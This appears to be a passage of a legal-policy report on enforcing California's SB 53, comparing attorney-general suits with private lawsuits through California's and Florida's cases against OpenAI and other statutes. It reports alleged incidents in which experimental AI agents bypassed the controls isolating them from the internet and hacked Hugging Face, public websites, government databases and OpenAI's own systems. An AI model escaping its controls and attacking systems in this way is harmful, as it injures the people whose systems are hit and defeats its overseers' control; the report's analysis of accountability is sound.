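The second claim is for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as using a road or breathing clean air. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), says the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

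If the state wins, the court can order OpenAI to abate the nuisance, meaning remove the danger. Abatement could include changing how the company isolates and monitors its models, and it could be expensive. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld an order that made three paint companies pay to remove lead paint from older California homes, but reduced the number of homes covered.

OpenAI could answer that breaking into one company's servers violates that company's private rights, and that many private injuries don't amount to a public one. The state will probably rely on the wider pattern it alleges, in which OpenAI's agents also attacked informational websites the public depends on, foreign government databases of health information, and OpenAI's own infrastructure. The nuisance claim applies existing law in a newer way than the unfair-competition claim does, and seems more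 likely to fail.

#### What OpenAI has said

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) included no reply from OpenAI on the day of the filing. According to Xinhua, the company had already acknowledged in an August 26 report that experimental models had bypassed the controls separating them from the internet and had compromised both its own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

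OpenAI also said the incident had not affected customer data. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI was referring to its own customers.

The parties also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. In its complaint, the state accuses the company of answering the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If this is accurate, the state had to sue without knowing the full list of incidents, even though it had subpoena power. The hospital would have no subpoena power before it filed its case.

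### Whether the suit uses SB 53

The complaint's cover cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. Its introduction doesn't mention SB 53, and neither do Johnson's and Xinhua's accounts of the complaint. The state seeks the $2,500 penalty, so it does not seem to be suing under SB 53's penalty section.

SB 53 may still play a part. The state could cite a breach of SB 53 as one of OpenAI's unlawful business practices without listing the act on the cover. The allegation that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies would fit that theory. So far, though, the state seems to use that allegation mainly to show that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

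SB 53's reporting threshold limits only the duty to report, so the rest of the act could still apply to the attack. The act also requires a developer's framework to cover the catastrophic risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. If OpenAI promised particular controls on its experimental models and didn't use them, the state could seek a penalty even though nobody was hurt. The state would need to identify the promise and show that OpenAI broke it, which may be difficult with a few dozen redacted documents.

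Bonta may also have preferred the general laws for practical reasons. They let him seek an injunction, which SB 53's penalty section doesn't mention, and OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations, which might exceed the total of many $1 million penalties. He also doesn't have to connect a test environment to a risk of mass death. If he later finds a clear breach of the framework, he can ask to amend the complaint.

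The nuisance claim may be the most useful part of the suit for the hospital. Section 3493 of California's Civil Code lets a private person sue over a public nuisance that is "specially injurious" to that person. The hospital's $40 million in losses is quite different from the general risk to internet users. The hospital would still need to persuade a court that careless AI testing or release is a public nuisance, so a ruling for Bonta on that point would help it considerably.

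The suit won't otherwise do much for victims, because restitution would go only to people who had paid OpenAI. If the state won at trial, later plaintiffs might be able to stop OpenAI from disputing facts the court had decided. A settlement in which OpenAI admitted nothing wouldn't give them that advantage.

### Florida's suit

Five months earlier, on June 1, Florida had sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and made teenagers dependent on it. The complaint looks much more like one an injured person would file.

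| | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Escapes from testing, and the Hugging Face attack | ChatGPT's effects on users and on people they harm |
| Defendants | OpenAI's nonprofit parent and main business | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman |
| Claims | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, gross negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance |
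| Penalty | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | Up to $10,000 per willful violation |
| Damages | Not sought | Sought, including punitive damages |

The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in its negligence count that OpenAI designed an unsafe product, tested it inadequately and failed to warn people about it. Two further counts are for strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. The office treats ChatGPT as a product and argues that safer designs were available. Private plaintiffs make the same kinds of claim, for example in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

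None of Florida's ten counts relies on a frontier AI safety law, so the suit illustrates what general law might do alone. But no court has tested it yet. OpenAI could object that ChatGPT is a service, that users and criminals caused the harm, or that the people who were hurt should bring the negligence claims themselves. California's suit avoids most of these disputes, because a claim under the Unfair Competition Law doesn't require the state to prove that OpenAI's conduct injured a particular person.

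One count of Florida's complaint also alleges that OpenAI collected data from children under 13 in violation of COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy. State attorneys general can sue under COPPA, but private people can't. Florida says it is treating the alleged violation as an unfair practice under its own consumer law, not using its power to enforce COPPA.

California could sue over SB 53 violations under the Unfair Competition Law in much the same way. The Florida count is a less helpful model for the hospital, because a court has little reason to worry that an attorney general is getting around limits on private suits. Florida's consumer law also expressly treats violations of certain other laws as violations of its own, so its text clearly supports basing the count on another law.

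### Staff and money

California doesn't seem to have published the staff or budget it assigns to enforcing SB 53. The complaint against OpenAI gives some indication of staffing. It lists eight state lawyers below Bonta's name: a senior assistant attorney general, two supervisors and five deputies. Eight full-time lawyers would probably cost the state about $1 million or more a year, though not all of these will work on the case full time. The most the state could win for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. An office that has to choose between cases therefore has a financial reason to prefer one with a larger possible recovery.

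The rules on how penalties are used also give the attorney general a reason to sue under the Unfair Competition Law rather than SB 53. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are reserved for enforcing consumer-protection laws, so a successful case helps fund later ones. SB 53 doesn't specify how its penalties must be used.

Three lawyers from Keller Postman, a private firm that usually represents plaintiffs, signed Florida's complaint alongside the state's own lawyers. Such an arrangement can give a small office enough people to litigate against a company of OpenAI's size, while the attorney general still decides whether to sue.

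Outsiders can also save an attorney general work without being hired. The Midas Project used public documents to compare OpenAI's promises with its published reports, and found three releases with no risk tiers. This method works only when the breach shows in the documents. If the hospital's developer had skipped the network test and then published a report saying that the model had passed, a watchdog would have found nothing missing from the report.

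## Arguments and evidence on private enforcement

When the Midas Project found three OpenAI releases without the promised risk tiers, it could only publish its findings. Legislators could have let it sue, or let people like the hospital sue, and either would have been ordinary in federal law. Farhang (2011), in *Litigation and Reform*, counted more than 1.6 million lawsuits enforcing federal laws over the previous decade, in fields from antitrust to labor, and private parties litigated about 97% of them. Legislators therefore need to justify letting only the attorney general enforce a law, although the count doesn't show that private enforcement works well, since one government case can achieve more than a thousand small private ones do.

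### What private suits could add

Public enforcers have limited staff. California listed eight state lawyers on its complaint against OpenAI, and it has several other large developers to watch. If injured companies could sue, their lawyers would do part of the enforcement at no cost to the state, which could then concentrate on violations that hurt nobody in particular. Stephenson (2005), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, lists this among the main benefits of private suits. Private lawyers also try new methods that public enforcers later copy. In housing discrimination cases, for example, they pioneered the use of "testers", usually a white applicant and a minority applicant with similar qualifications who apply for the same home.

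This division of labor can fail. Stephenson cites research finding that the federal government pursued small, easy housing and job discrimination cases and left the difficult ones to private lawyers. A state can also hire private lawyers without letting private parties sue, as Florida did for its case against OpenAI, but this solves the staffing problem only for cases the attorney general wants to bring.

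Politics may discourage an attorney general from bringing a case. Voters elect the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois, and the companies these officials would have to sue are rich and politically active. The San Francisco Public Press put the combined market value of the five Bay Area companies covered by SB 53 at nearly $5.7 trillion in 2025, and reported that Meta had launched a political fund to resist AI regulation. Stephenson cites a study finding that nuclear power companies that spent more on lobbying were less likely to face enforcement by their federal regulator.

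Elections can also make an attorney general more active, because voters can remove one who ignores a disaster, a pressure the hospital's lawyers don't face. The industry's influence didn't stop Bonta from suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The worry about political influence is more convincing for violations that never make the news, such as a missing risk tier.

Victims may also know things that the state doesn't. After the attack, the hospital would have records of when the agent got in, what it did and which account it used. But it wouldn't know that the developer had skipped a test, and the engineers who knew that might not know about the attack. A lawsuit can bring these facts together, because each side can demand the other's documents. A judge can dismiss the complaint before that stage, though, if it offers only a guess about what happened inside the company. Victims therefore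 have a much smaller information advantage here than in wage cases, where workers can see the violation on their own pay slips.

Compensation is the argument for private enforcement that matters most to the hospital. The San Francisco Public Press divided SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty by the 50 victims in the act's definition of a catastrophe and got $20,000 per life. This calculation isn't quite right, because the penalty is for breaking a disclosure or safety promise, and families could still sue for wrongful death. The best reply to the compensation argument is that the statutes preserve ordinary tort claims, so most victims don't need a new right to sue. A new right would help victims, possibly including the hospital, whose tort claims fail for reasons unrelated to the merits of the test, such as the limits on recovering purely financial losses.

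### Why private enforcers might sue too much

Economists have formalized the complaint that private plaintiffs bring too many cases. In *The Private Enforcement of Law*, Landes and Posner (1974) imagined a system in which anyone who catches an offender keeps the fine.

Suppose that a violation does $40 million of harm and that the state catches one violator in four. For violators to expect to pay for the harm they do, the fine has to be the harm divided by the chance of getting caught:

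$40 million ÷ 0.25 = $160 million

A high fine lets the state spend less on investigators, since it makes up for the violators who escape. But a private enforcer who can keep a $160 million fine has reason to investigate more. Others will join in, and the chance of getting caught might rise to 60%. Violators would then expect to pay $96 million for $40 million of harm. Companies would respond by taking precautions that cost more than the accidents they prevent, or by holding back useful products.

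Landes and Posner show that the legislature can't fully solve the problem by lowering the fine. Under private enforcement, a higher fine attracts more enforcers and so raises the chance that violators are caught. The best public system would usually combine a higher fine with fewer investigators, which a private industry that responds to profit can't do.

This argument is much stronger against bounties than against the hospital's claim. The hospital would recover only its own $40 million loss, so an inflated award would not motivate it to sue. No one else could bring that claim, so enforcers would not race to sue first. A law that awarded a fixed sum to any user for any breach would be closer to the system in the model.

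Landes and Posner also worried about rules that cover more than their drafters intended. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its whole framework, including the unimportant parts. If a developer promised in its framework to complete a review within ten days and took eleven, it would have broken the law. An attorney general would ignore this, but a private plaintiff who could collect money for it might sue. Making losing plaintiffs pay the developer's costs wouldn't deter this suit, because the plaintiff would win.

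A legislature can largely avoid such suits by requiring plaintiffs to prove that the violation injured them. The late memo, for example, did not cause the break-in to the hospital's network. Under that rule, however, private plaintiffs could not sue over a serious violation until it hurt someone. The Midas Project would still depend on the attorney general to act on its complaints about OpenAI.

Landes and Posner acknowledged that officials can abuse their discretion by enforcing a law harshly against political opponents and leniently against friends, or against every company in a market except one. An attorney general could do this under SB 53, and a developer would find it hard to prove. Private suits would make selective enforcement less useful, since a friendly attorney general couldn't stop a company's victims from suing.

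### Settlements and conflicting rulings

A developer may pay to settle a weak case because defending it could cost millions of dollars, expose internal emails about safety and distract engineers. Documents disclosed in the lawsuit might also reveal how to get around a model's safeguards. Stephenson describes "strike suits", which plaintiffs bring mainly to get a settlement, and notes that government agencies are supposed to be better at screening out such claims.

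Large frontier developers, however, can better afford a legal defense than most companies, and judges can keep sensitive documents confidential. The pressure to settle depends mainly on the size of the possible award. A plaintiff who must prove a $40 million loss puts less pressure on a developer to settle than one who can claim a fixed sum for each of millions of users.

Class actions, in which one lawsuit covers many people's claims, create the opposite danger, that settlements will be too small. Each class member usually has too little at stake to supervise the lawyers. Landes and Posner pointed out that a defendant and the class's lawyers can both gain from a settlement with higher legal fees and lower damages. This is one reason judges have to approve class settlements.

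Private suits could also produce inconsistent rulings. If two victims sued over GPT-5.3-Codex, one judge might accept OpenAI's reading of its framework and another reject it. Until an appeals court settled the question, OpenAI wouldn't know which safeguards the framework required.

Landes and Posner suggested that an agency could interpret a statute before private enforcement began. California is badly placed to do that because, according to the Assembly committee that analyzed SB 53, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust parts of the act by regulation. New York's new office can write regulations, so it could clarify the rules for everyone.

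Public enforcement doesn't guarantee consistency either. Once the New York and Illinois acts take effect, three attorneys general will enforce nearly the same wording. If they rarely sue, developers may go years without any ruling, which would leave them no better informed than conflicting rulings would.

### Would developers promise less?

Private suits might lead developers to write vaguer frameworks. Stephenson gives the example of the nursing home industry, which helped the government write rules. Plaintiffs later based fraud suits on violations of those rules. Companies that expect this will be slower to help write clear standards.

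The risk is greater under SB 53 because the developer writes the standard alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that nothing in the act stops a company from declaring that it does essentially nothing about these risks, and that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. A developer that wanted to skip the network test could therefore remove its promise to run the test first. It would have to publish its reasons, which might be embarrassing, but it could prefer that to facing a $40 million claim.

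Some evidence suggests that companies would prefer to disclose less. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general access to unredacted safety plans. In response, the state's Chamber of Commerce argued that no disclosures would be better than redactions that needed explanation, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

The best reply is that a weak framework doesn't protect a developer from an ordinary negligence claim. If most large developers test for network hacking and one deletes that test from its framework, the hospital can use the deletion to argue that the developer knew about the danger and chose to ignore it. Customers and insurers may also ask why the developer dropped the test. Still, the hospital would usually find it easier to prove that a developer broke a specific promise than that a reasonable developer would have made one. As long as the law sets no minimum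 standard, a private right to sue over broken frameworks would expose the developers that promise the most to the most liability.

The same concern applies to the act's wider purpose. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and companies may volunteer less evidence if plaintiffs can use it. But lawsuits also generate evidence. If California's complaint is accurate, most of the times OpenAI lost control of its agents became known only because the state investigated.

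### Regulation, liability or both

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, examined when society needs safety rules at all and when it can instead make people pay for the harm they cause. He identified four considerations, which point in different directions for frontier AI.

- **Knowledge.** Developers know more than regulators about what their models can do and what each test costs. This favors liability, which leaves them to choose the precautions.
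- **Ability to pay.** A disaster could cost more than even a very large company owns. The company has no financial reason to worry about losses beyond that point, so this favors regulation.
- **The chance of escaping a suit.** Victims may not be able to trace an attack to a particular model, or to a test that the developer skipped. This also favors regulation.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts spend money on liability mainly after someone gets hurt, while regulators have to monitor everyone. This favors liability, though SB 53 is cheap to run because it asks officials to do so little.

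Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that using liability and regulation together is generally better for society than using either alone, because each partly makes up for the other's weakness. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information. Liability gives companies too little incentive to reduce risk because they may not be sued or may be unable to pay in full.

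This is a good argument for keeping the hospital's negligence claim alongside the attorney general's penalty, but a weaker one for letting the hospital sue under SB 53 itself. The liability Shavell describes is for causing harm, whatever the company promised, whereas a claim under SB 53 would be for breaking a rule the company wrote.

### A deterrence calculation

Suppose that skipping the network test saves the developer $20 million, perhaps because it can release the model two weeks earlier. If the developer cares only about money, SB 53 will deter it when the expected penalty is at least as large as the saving:

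number of violations × $1 million × chance of a penalty ≥ $20 million

A court must count 20 violations if the attorney general catches every violation, and 80 if the chance of catching each one is 25%, assuming it imposes the maximum penalty each time.

New York's $3 million penalty for each subsequent violation reduces the number if "subsequent" means any violation after the first. The table compares the two states with the hospital's claim after the attack. For the hospital, the percentage is the chance that it discovers the skipped test, wins and collects.

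| | 100% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Violations needed to offset the $20 million saving in California | 20 | 80 |
| Violations needed in New York | 8 | 28 |
| Expected value of the hospital's $40 million claim | $40 million | $10 million |

In California, the attorney general could allege three violations over the skipped test and the false report. The expected penalty would be $3 million if detection were certain and $750,000 if the chance of detection were 25%. The developer would probably do better financially to skip the test and pay the penalty if caught.

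The hospital's $40 million claim is twice the developer's $20 million saving, but with a 25% chance of recovery it is worth only $10 million, so the developer still comes out ahead. The developer also decides before anyone knows whether an attack will happen. If the untested model has a 10% chance of causing one, the expected cost of the hospital's claim is $4 million if recovery is certain and $1 million if the chance of recovery is 25%. That is only a little more than the expected penalty for three violations.

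This isn't necessarily a failure of tort law, because spending $20 million to prevent a 10% chance of a $40 million loss would be wasteful. The calculation changes if the model could attack 20 hospitals at once. Total losses would be $800 million, and the expected cost on the release date would be $80 million, or $20 million if the hospitals recovered damages only a quarter of the time. The developer would then have a reason to run the test even on the less favorable assumption. SB 53's maximum penalty wouldn't rise in the same way, because it depends on the number of violations, not the number of victims.

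The penalty's one advantage is that the state can collect it even when no attack happens. The calculation leaves out bad publicity and suits for larger sums under the Unfair Competition Law, which may well deter a developer more than SB 53's penalty does.

### Biometric privacy in Illinois and Texas

Illinois in 2008 and Texas in 2009 passed similar laws requiring companies to get consent before collecting biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and face scans. Illinois lets individuals sue, while Texas leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

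#### Private suits in Illinois

The Illinois law allows "any person aggrieved" by a violation to recover either a fixed sum or actual damages, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted intentionally. Winners can also recover their legal fees.

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, an amusement park took a boy's thumbprint for his season pass without the notice and written consent that Illinois law requires. His mother sued on his behalf, alleging no other harm. The Illinois Supreme Court (2019) let the case go ahead because the violation had denied the boy his right to control his biometric information. The court noted that private lawsuits were the law's only enforcement mechanism, so companies needed a strong reason to comply before anything went wrong. It also thought that compliance "should not be difficult".

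Lawyers later filed well over a thousand suits, many over fingerprint scanners that employees used to clock in. The largest early settlement was with Facebook, whose users sued in 2015 over a feature that recognized faces in photographs. Facebook offered $550 million, then raised its offer to $650 million after the judge doubted that the first was enough. A court approved the settlement in 2021, and about 1.6 million people received nearly $400 each. Judicial supervision helped the class in the very situation that worried Landes and Posner.

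*Cothron v. White Castle* shows how private enforcement can lead to excessive damages. White Castle required employees to scan their fingerprints to use its computers, and in 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that each scan was a separate violation, as the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023) summarizes. Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023) reports the company's estimate that damages for up to 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion, or about $1.8 million per worker, for scans that had caused them no obvious harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had filed a brief urging the court not to count each scan separately.

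The majority softened the result by describing damages as discretionary. It cited an earlier decision that a trial judge could choose an award that would deter violations "without destroying a defendant's business", as Crowell & Moring's *Ill. BIPA Rulings Highlight Safety Valve for Defendants* (2023) explains. A few months later, a federal judge cited *Cothron* in throwing out a $228 million award against the railway company BNSF, the National Law Review reported. The award came from multiplying $5,000 by 45,600 violations. White Castle eventually settled for about $9.4 million, a tiny fraction of its estimate.

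The court had also suggested that legislators deal with excessive damages, and in August 2024 they amended the law. A company that repeatedly collects the same person's biometric data in the same way now owes that person at most one recovery. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases already pending when legislators passed it, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). One plaintiff, Reginald Clay, alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans. Separate awards for each scan could have totaled $7.5 million, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. He can now recover no more than $5,000 for the scans unless his actual damages were higher.

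#### Public enforcement in Texas

The Texas law allows a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, but the state brought no suit under it for more than a decade, until Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in February 2022. By then Illinois users had won their settlement, and Facebook had announced that it was shutting down its face-recognition system.

Once Texas acted, it got more money. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion, and Google agreed in 2025 to pay $1.375 billion, though Google's settlement also resolved claims about location tracking and private browsing.

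| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | The person whose rights the company violated | The attorney general |
| Amount per violation | Damages of $1,000 or $5,000, or actual damages if greater | Civil penalty of up to $25,000 |
| First suit against Facebook over face recognition | 2015 | 2022 |
| Facebook or Meta settlement | $650 million | $1.4 billion |
| Who received the money | Users who filed claims, and their lawyers | The state |

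The last two settlements do not show that an attorney general is a stronger enforcer. Texas has more than twice as many people as Illinois, and Meta's payments come to roughly $50 per resident in both states. Texas could also threaten a penalty for each violation at least five times as large as the Illinois damages. And Paxton could learn from seven years of litigation in Illinois, which had shown that these claims could survive in court. This history fits Stephenson's point about private lawyers trying new theories first.

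The clearer differences are in timing and targets. Private plaintiffs sued Facebook while it was still using the feature, but they also sued restaurants and other ordinary employers over time clocks. Paxton sued two of the richest companies in the world and brought no cases over time clocks. Someone who thinks the harm came mainly from large technology companies will prefer his choice of defendants, but not the 13-year wait for the suits.

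### Why AI safety promises may behave differently

Illinois's experience with suits over fingerprint scans may be a poor guide to what private suits would do under SB 53. Fingerprint scans happen every day, and the people scanned know about them and have an individual right to refuse. A developer's breach of its safety framework may happen once, inside the company, and violate a promise made to the public in general. A company can comply with the Illinois law by handing out a form, while complying with a safety framework may mean delaying a product for weeks.

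If California added the Illinois remedy to SB 53, a court would first have to decide who was "aggrieved" by a skipped test. If every user of the model qualified, one million users could claim at least $1 billion, even if the model never hurt anyone. If only people with actual losses qualified, there might be no plaintiffs for years, and then a disaster might produce more than the developer could pay. The Illinois law avoided this problem because each violation had a specific victim.

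Courts also have fewer chances to correct their mistakes when disasters are rare. Illinois judges and legislators needed 16 years and many lawsuits to reach a workable measure of damages. The first major private case in AI safety might concern the kind of disaster that SB 53 was meant to prevent.

Texas's biometric privacy case against Meta isn't a close model for enforcing SB 53 either. Attorney General Paxton had leverage because a company like Meta could have violated the biometric law millions of times. California would need 1,400 violations at SB 53's maximum penalty to match Meta's settlement.

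### Where people stand

Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, presented the bill's limits as a reason to support it. When Diane Dixon, a Republican from Newport Beach, asked in September 2025 how legislators could know that it wouldn't stifle innovation, he replied that it was "very light touch", the San Francisco Public Press reported. He also warned that doing nothing could lead to a much harsher reaction after an accident. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, defended its transparency rules as "evidence-generating policy".

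Anthropic publicly supported SB 53. OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom that companies following federal or international frameworks should count as complying with state rules. That would have left fewer violations for public or private enforcers to pursue.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected mainly to SB 53's lack of standards and preferred the original RAISE Act, with its ban on unreasonably risky releases. This criticism is more basic than one about who may sue, because private plaintiffs can do little under a law with few requirements.

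Tsalidis (2026) goes further in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, as people who carry out activities like blasting already are, so victims wouldn't need to discover that a developer had skipped a test. It might not cover the hospital, though, because it focuses on catastrophes and the hospital's loss is relatively small. Tsalidis had earlier told the San Francisco Public Press that even a low fine sends a message to technology companies, because without any penalty they have "absolutely no reason to comply".

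Lily Li, founder of Metaverse Law, predicted that consumers would sue under other laws, using companies' disclosures as evidence of unfair or deceptive practices, according to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*. Plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law and Edelson PC have likewise relied on other laws in their complaints against OpenAI.

Scholars disagree about private enforcement, both in general and for AI. In *The Promise and Perils of Private Enforcement*, Norris (2022) argues that traditional private suits usually strengthen democratic government by letting people take part in it, while newer kinds often undermine it. The best-known example of the newer kinds is Texas's 2021 abortion law, which lets strangers sue without having been injured. The hospital's claim would be a traditional suit.

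Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025. He argued that differing state liability rules would slow innovation and hurt smaller developers, and that it was too early to rely on tort law because norms for AI were still forming. His concern about small companies has little bearing on SB 53's framework duty, which applies only to large developers. His point about norms is stronger, since a jury can't easily decide what a reasonable developer would do before developers have settled on common practices. Published frameworks may gradually solve that problem by showing what most developers do.

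### Weil's case for tort liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has made the most developed argument for relying on private lawsuits. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) answers Frazier that a moratorium would remove the emerging means of holding companies accountable and leave nothing in their place. He had earlier disagreed with Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose position is much closer to his. They wanted tort law to fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without bearing the cost.

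Catastrophes are the hardest case for this view. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. A company can't pay for losses many times its own value, and there may be no courts left after the worst disasters. He therefore proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller cases, so that developers pay for the larger risk in advance.

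An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that releasing the untested model carried a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe that nobody could compensate. The expected harm is $100 million. Suppose there was also a 10% chance of a smaller accident, like the attack on the hospital, that would end in a judgment against the developer. For the developer to face the full $100 million risk when it decides on the release, the punitive award in the smaller case would have to be $1 billion:

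$100 million ÷ 0.10 = $1 billion

That is 25 times the hospital's loss. The U.S. Supreme Court has indicated that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensatory award, so Weil's proposal might need a change in the law as well as a willing jury. The proposal also resembles the system Landes and Posner criticized, because a single plaintiff could collect far more than its own loss.

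In a February 2026 talk, Weil combined these damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Insurance would help with Shavell's concern about companies that can't pay, at least up to the amount insurers will cover.

Weil also acknowledged in an online comment that the threat of liability could lead companies to eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much about the catastrophic risk. For example, a developer could train its model to stay out of hospital networks without reducing its general hacking ability. Weil would therefore make the punitive award depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. In the hospital's case, a jury would have to estimate that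 effect from one attack on one network, guided by little more than the two sides' experts.

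## Designs that combine public and private enforcement

Several statutes compromise between leaving enforcement to the attorney general and letting any victim sue for damages. California's Proposition 65 lets private parties enforce its toxic chemical warning rules, and the state's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) lets workers collect penalties for labor violations. The federal False Claims Act rewards people who expose fraud against the government. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) lets disabled customers sue a business, but only for an injunction.

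| | Proposition 65 | PAGA | False Claims Act | ADA suits against businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Anyone acting in the public interest | An employee who personally suffered the violation | Anyone with evidence of the fraud, usually an insider | A disabled person who faces discrimination |
| Notice | 60 days, to the company and public prosecutors | 65 days, to the employer and the state labor agency | A secret complaint, with the evidence, for at least 60 days | None |
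| What the government can stop | The private suit, by suing first | The private suit, by citing the employer first | Almost anything: it can take over, settle or dismiss the case | Nothing, though it can bring its own case |
| What the private side keeps | 25% of penalties, plus legal fees | 35% of penalties, plus legal fees | 15% to 30% of the recovery, plus legal fees | Legal fees only |

### Proposition 65

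California voters adopted Proposition 65 in 1986. A private enforcer who accuses a business of failing to give a warning must certify that an expert has reviewed the facts. The attorney general receives the evidence behind the certificate and must send both sides a letter if the claim seems to have no merit, but the letter doesn't block the suit. A public prosecutor can block the private suit by filing a case over the same violation and pursuing it diligently. The maximum penalty is $2,500 a day for each violation.

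Private enforcers sent more than 5,000 notices in 2024. In 2018, according to the attorney general's figures, they reached 829 settlements worth about $35 million, more than three quarters of which went to lawyers' fees and costs. The average settlement was about $42,000, often less than a company would spend defending itself. These figures support the complaint that lawyers bring many of these suits for the fees. But companies have also removed chemicals from their products to avoid being sued, a benefit the settlement figures don't capture.

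The law produces so many cases partly because violations are easy to find. An enforcer can buy a product and have a laboratory test it, and the business then has to prove that the exposure is low enough to need no warning. It is much harder for an outsider to detect that an AI developer has skipped a safety test.

### The Private Attorneys General Act

Under PAGA, which took effect in 2004, a worker sues on behalf of California's labor agency. The agency can investigate first, but the state's Legislative Analyst reported in 2016 that California had reviewed or investigated fewer than 1% of the notices it had received.

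Employers put a measure to repeal PAGA on the November 2024 ballot, then withdrew it after business and labor groups agreed on a reform. Workers' share of the penalties rose from 25% to 35%, and courts gained the power to order employers to comply. In return, an employer that took all reasonable steps to comply before it received a notice now usually owes no more than 15% of the normal penalty. One that takes those steps within 60 days after the notice owes no more than 30%.

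For example, an employer with 200 workers that broke a rule in each of 26 pay periods could owe $520,000 at the standard $100 per worker per period. The 15% limit reduces this to $78,000, of which the workers would share $27,300, or about $137 each. The reform doesn't seem to have discouraged claims at first, since workers filed roughly 7,800 notices in 2023 and more than 9,000 in 2024.

The discount is the part most worth copying for AI. A legislature could offer it to developers that regularly check their own compliance and fix the problems they find, which would protect careful companies from suits over late memos. But SB 53's maximum penalty is already so low that a discount would give developers little reason to make these checks and fixes.

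### Whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act

A whistleblower under the False Claims Act files a complaint that stays secret while the Justice Department investigates. If the department then takes over the case, the whistleblower normally gets 15% to 25% of the recovery. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone and receive 25% to 30% of any recovery. A company that defrauds the government owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

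In the year to September 2025, whistleblowers filed 1,297 of these suits. The Justice Department reported recovering more than $6.8 billion under the act that year, most of it from whistleblower cases. Historically, the large recoveries have come mainly from cases the government joined. The law therefore serves more to get inside information to public enforcers than to replace them.

### Suits limited to injunctions

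The Americans with Disabilities Act lets a customer who uses a wheelchair sue to make a restaurant install a ramp. The customer can't recover damages, but the U.S. attorney general can seek both damages for victims and civil penalties. No official annual count of the private suits exists, but the law firm Seyfarth Shaw counted about 8,800 in federal courts in 2024.

That number shows that legal fees alone can attract many lawyers, although California's record is somewhat misleading because a state law there adds at least $4,000 in damages for the same violation.

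An injunction-only rule would protect AI developers from ruinous damages awards. But under a 2001 U.S. Supreme Court decision, a plaintiff in federal court usually gets no attorney's fees if the company fixes the problem before the judge rules. A developer that skipped a required test could ignore a watchdog group until it sued, run the test the following week and owe nothing. California courts can award fees under state law when a suit caused the company to change its conduct.

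### The skipped test under two of these models

Suppose California added Proposition 65's procedure to SB 53 and kept the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The hospital could notify the attorney general about the skipped test and sue after 60 days if no public prosecutor had done so. If the court found three violations, the penalty could reach $3 million. The hospital would keep up to $750,000 plus its legal fees, and would still need a negligence claim to recover the rest of its $40 million loss.

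Watchdogs would gain more. The Midas Project could have sued OpenAI over the missing risk tiers without waiting for an injury. If a court counted 12 violations, the group could keep up to $3 million of a $12 million penalty. But the procedure would have done little to prevent the hospital attack, because nobody outside the developer could have certified that the test hadn't happened.

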